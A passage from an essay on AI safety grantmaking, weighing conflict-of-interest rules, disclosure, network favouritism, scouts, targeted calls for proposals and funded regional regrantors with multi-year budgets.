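Under the usual conflict-of-interest rule, people should not judge their friends. In one round of Community Building Grants, the program's leader had socialized enough with an applicant that colleagues took over the assessment. Manifund relies more on disclosure. For instance, one regrantor who backed Lightcone Infrastructure included a conflict-of-interest note in the Manifund entry explaining the grant.

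In a field this small, strict conflict-of-interest rules exclude the people who know most. They can also prevent applicants from getting grants, since *ACX Grants Results 2025* lists complicated conflicts of interest among the reasons why some good ideas got no money. Disclosure has fewer drawbacks, but a donor who reads that a regrantor and a recipient are friends still doesn't know whether the friendship affected the decision.

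As a compromise, a grantmaker who knows an applicant could write a reference, state the relationship and let someone else score the application. This would add almost no work at a fund with several managers. It is harder in regranting, which is fast because one person decides. Manifund could ask for a second regrantor's agreement only when a grant is above, say, $50,000 and the regrantor and applicant are close. That rule would have affected only a few of its 2025 grants.

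None of these rules would stop reviewers from favouring people who share their beliefs. One study of scientific peer review found signs of favouritism even among reviewers who were too distant from the authors to gain much from it, and attributed this mainly to shared schools of thought. The researchers concluded that recusing close colleagues was not enough and recommended recruiting reviewers from different professional networks. In AI safety, a grantmaker and an applicant who have never met may have read the same forums for ten years and agree about which problems matter. Someone who came to the subject through Kenyan data protection law could lose out to that applicant.

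### Scouts and regrantors in other regions

Scouts can help if good people don't apply, and Lightcone Commons expects its evaluators to look for new opportunities as well as vet applications. But scouts tend to find people in their own circles. The second round of EA Grants, for example, accepted only people whom others had referred. It granted about $850,000, some 80% more than the open round before it. CEA later acknowledged that closed rounds had relied too heavily on the grantmakers' network, which was geographically clustered.

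Calls for proposals can also steer money towards neglected places. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offered around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. The first form took under an hour, and the foundation expected to reply within four weeks. However, most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million, so few would be small. A call for work about certain countries also does not necessarily favour applicants based there, since a think tank in London could apply to write about Brazil.

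Of these remedies, giving a budget to someone who lives in the region would improve vetting the most. A regrantor in Nairobi could check on groups there in person, as a Berlin grantmaker can in Germany. In the example of two equally good applicants, this would raise the 30% towards 90% for people in Nairobi. A local regrantor could also bring in applications from people who would never write to a fund in California. SFF, Manifund and Lightcone Commons could all give someone in the region a budget under their present rules, since each lets a donor or an organizer choose who gets one.

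The budget would have to continue whatever the first results were. Under a formula like SFF's, a regrantor whose taste differed from the evaluators' would gradually run out of money. A budget fixed for two or three years and then reviewed would be fairer. At $50,000 a year each, three regrantors would cost $450,000 over three years, less than half of what grantmaking.ai gave away in July.

A local regrantor could also favour people they know. In the 2019 debate, one commenter proposed that national effective altruism groups should distribute the money for community building in their own countries, because they knew the local conditions. That would help newcomers whom the national group likes. But in a city with only one AI safety organization, its founder might have to judge former colleagues, rivals and people who left after an argument, and an applicant on bad terms with the founder would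 have nowhere else to apply. Having two regrantors per region would reduce this risk, as would letting anyone they turn down apply to an open fund abroad.
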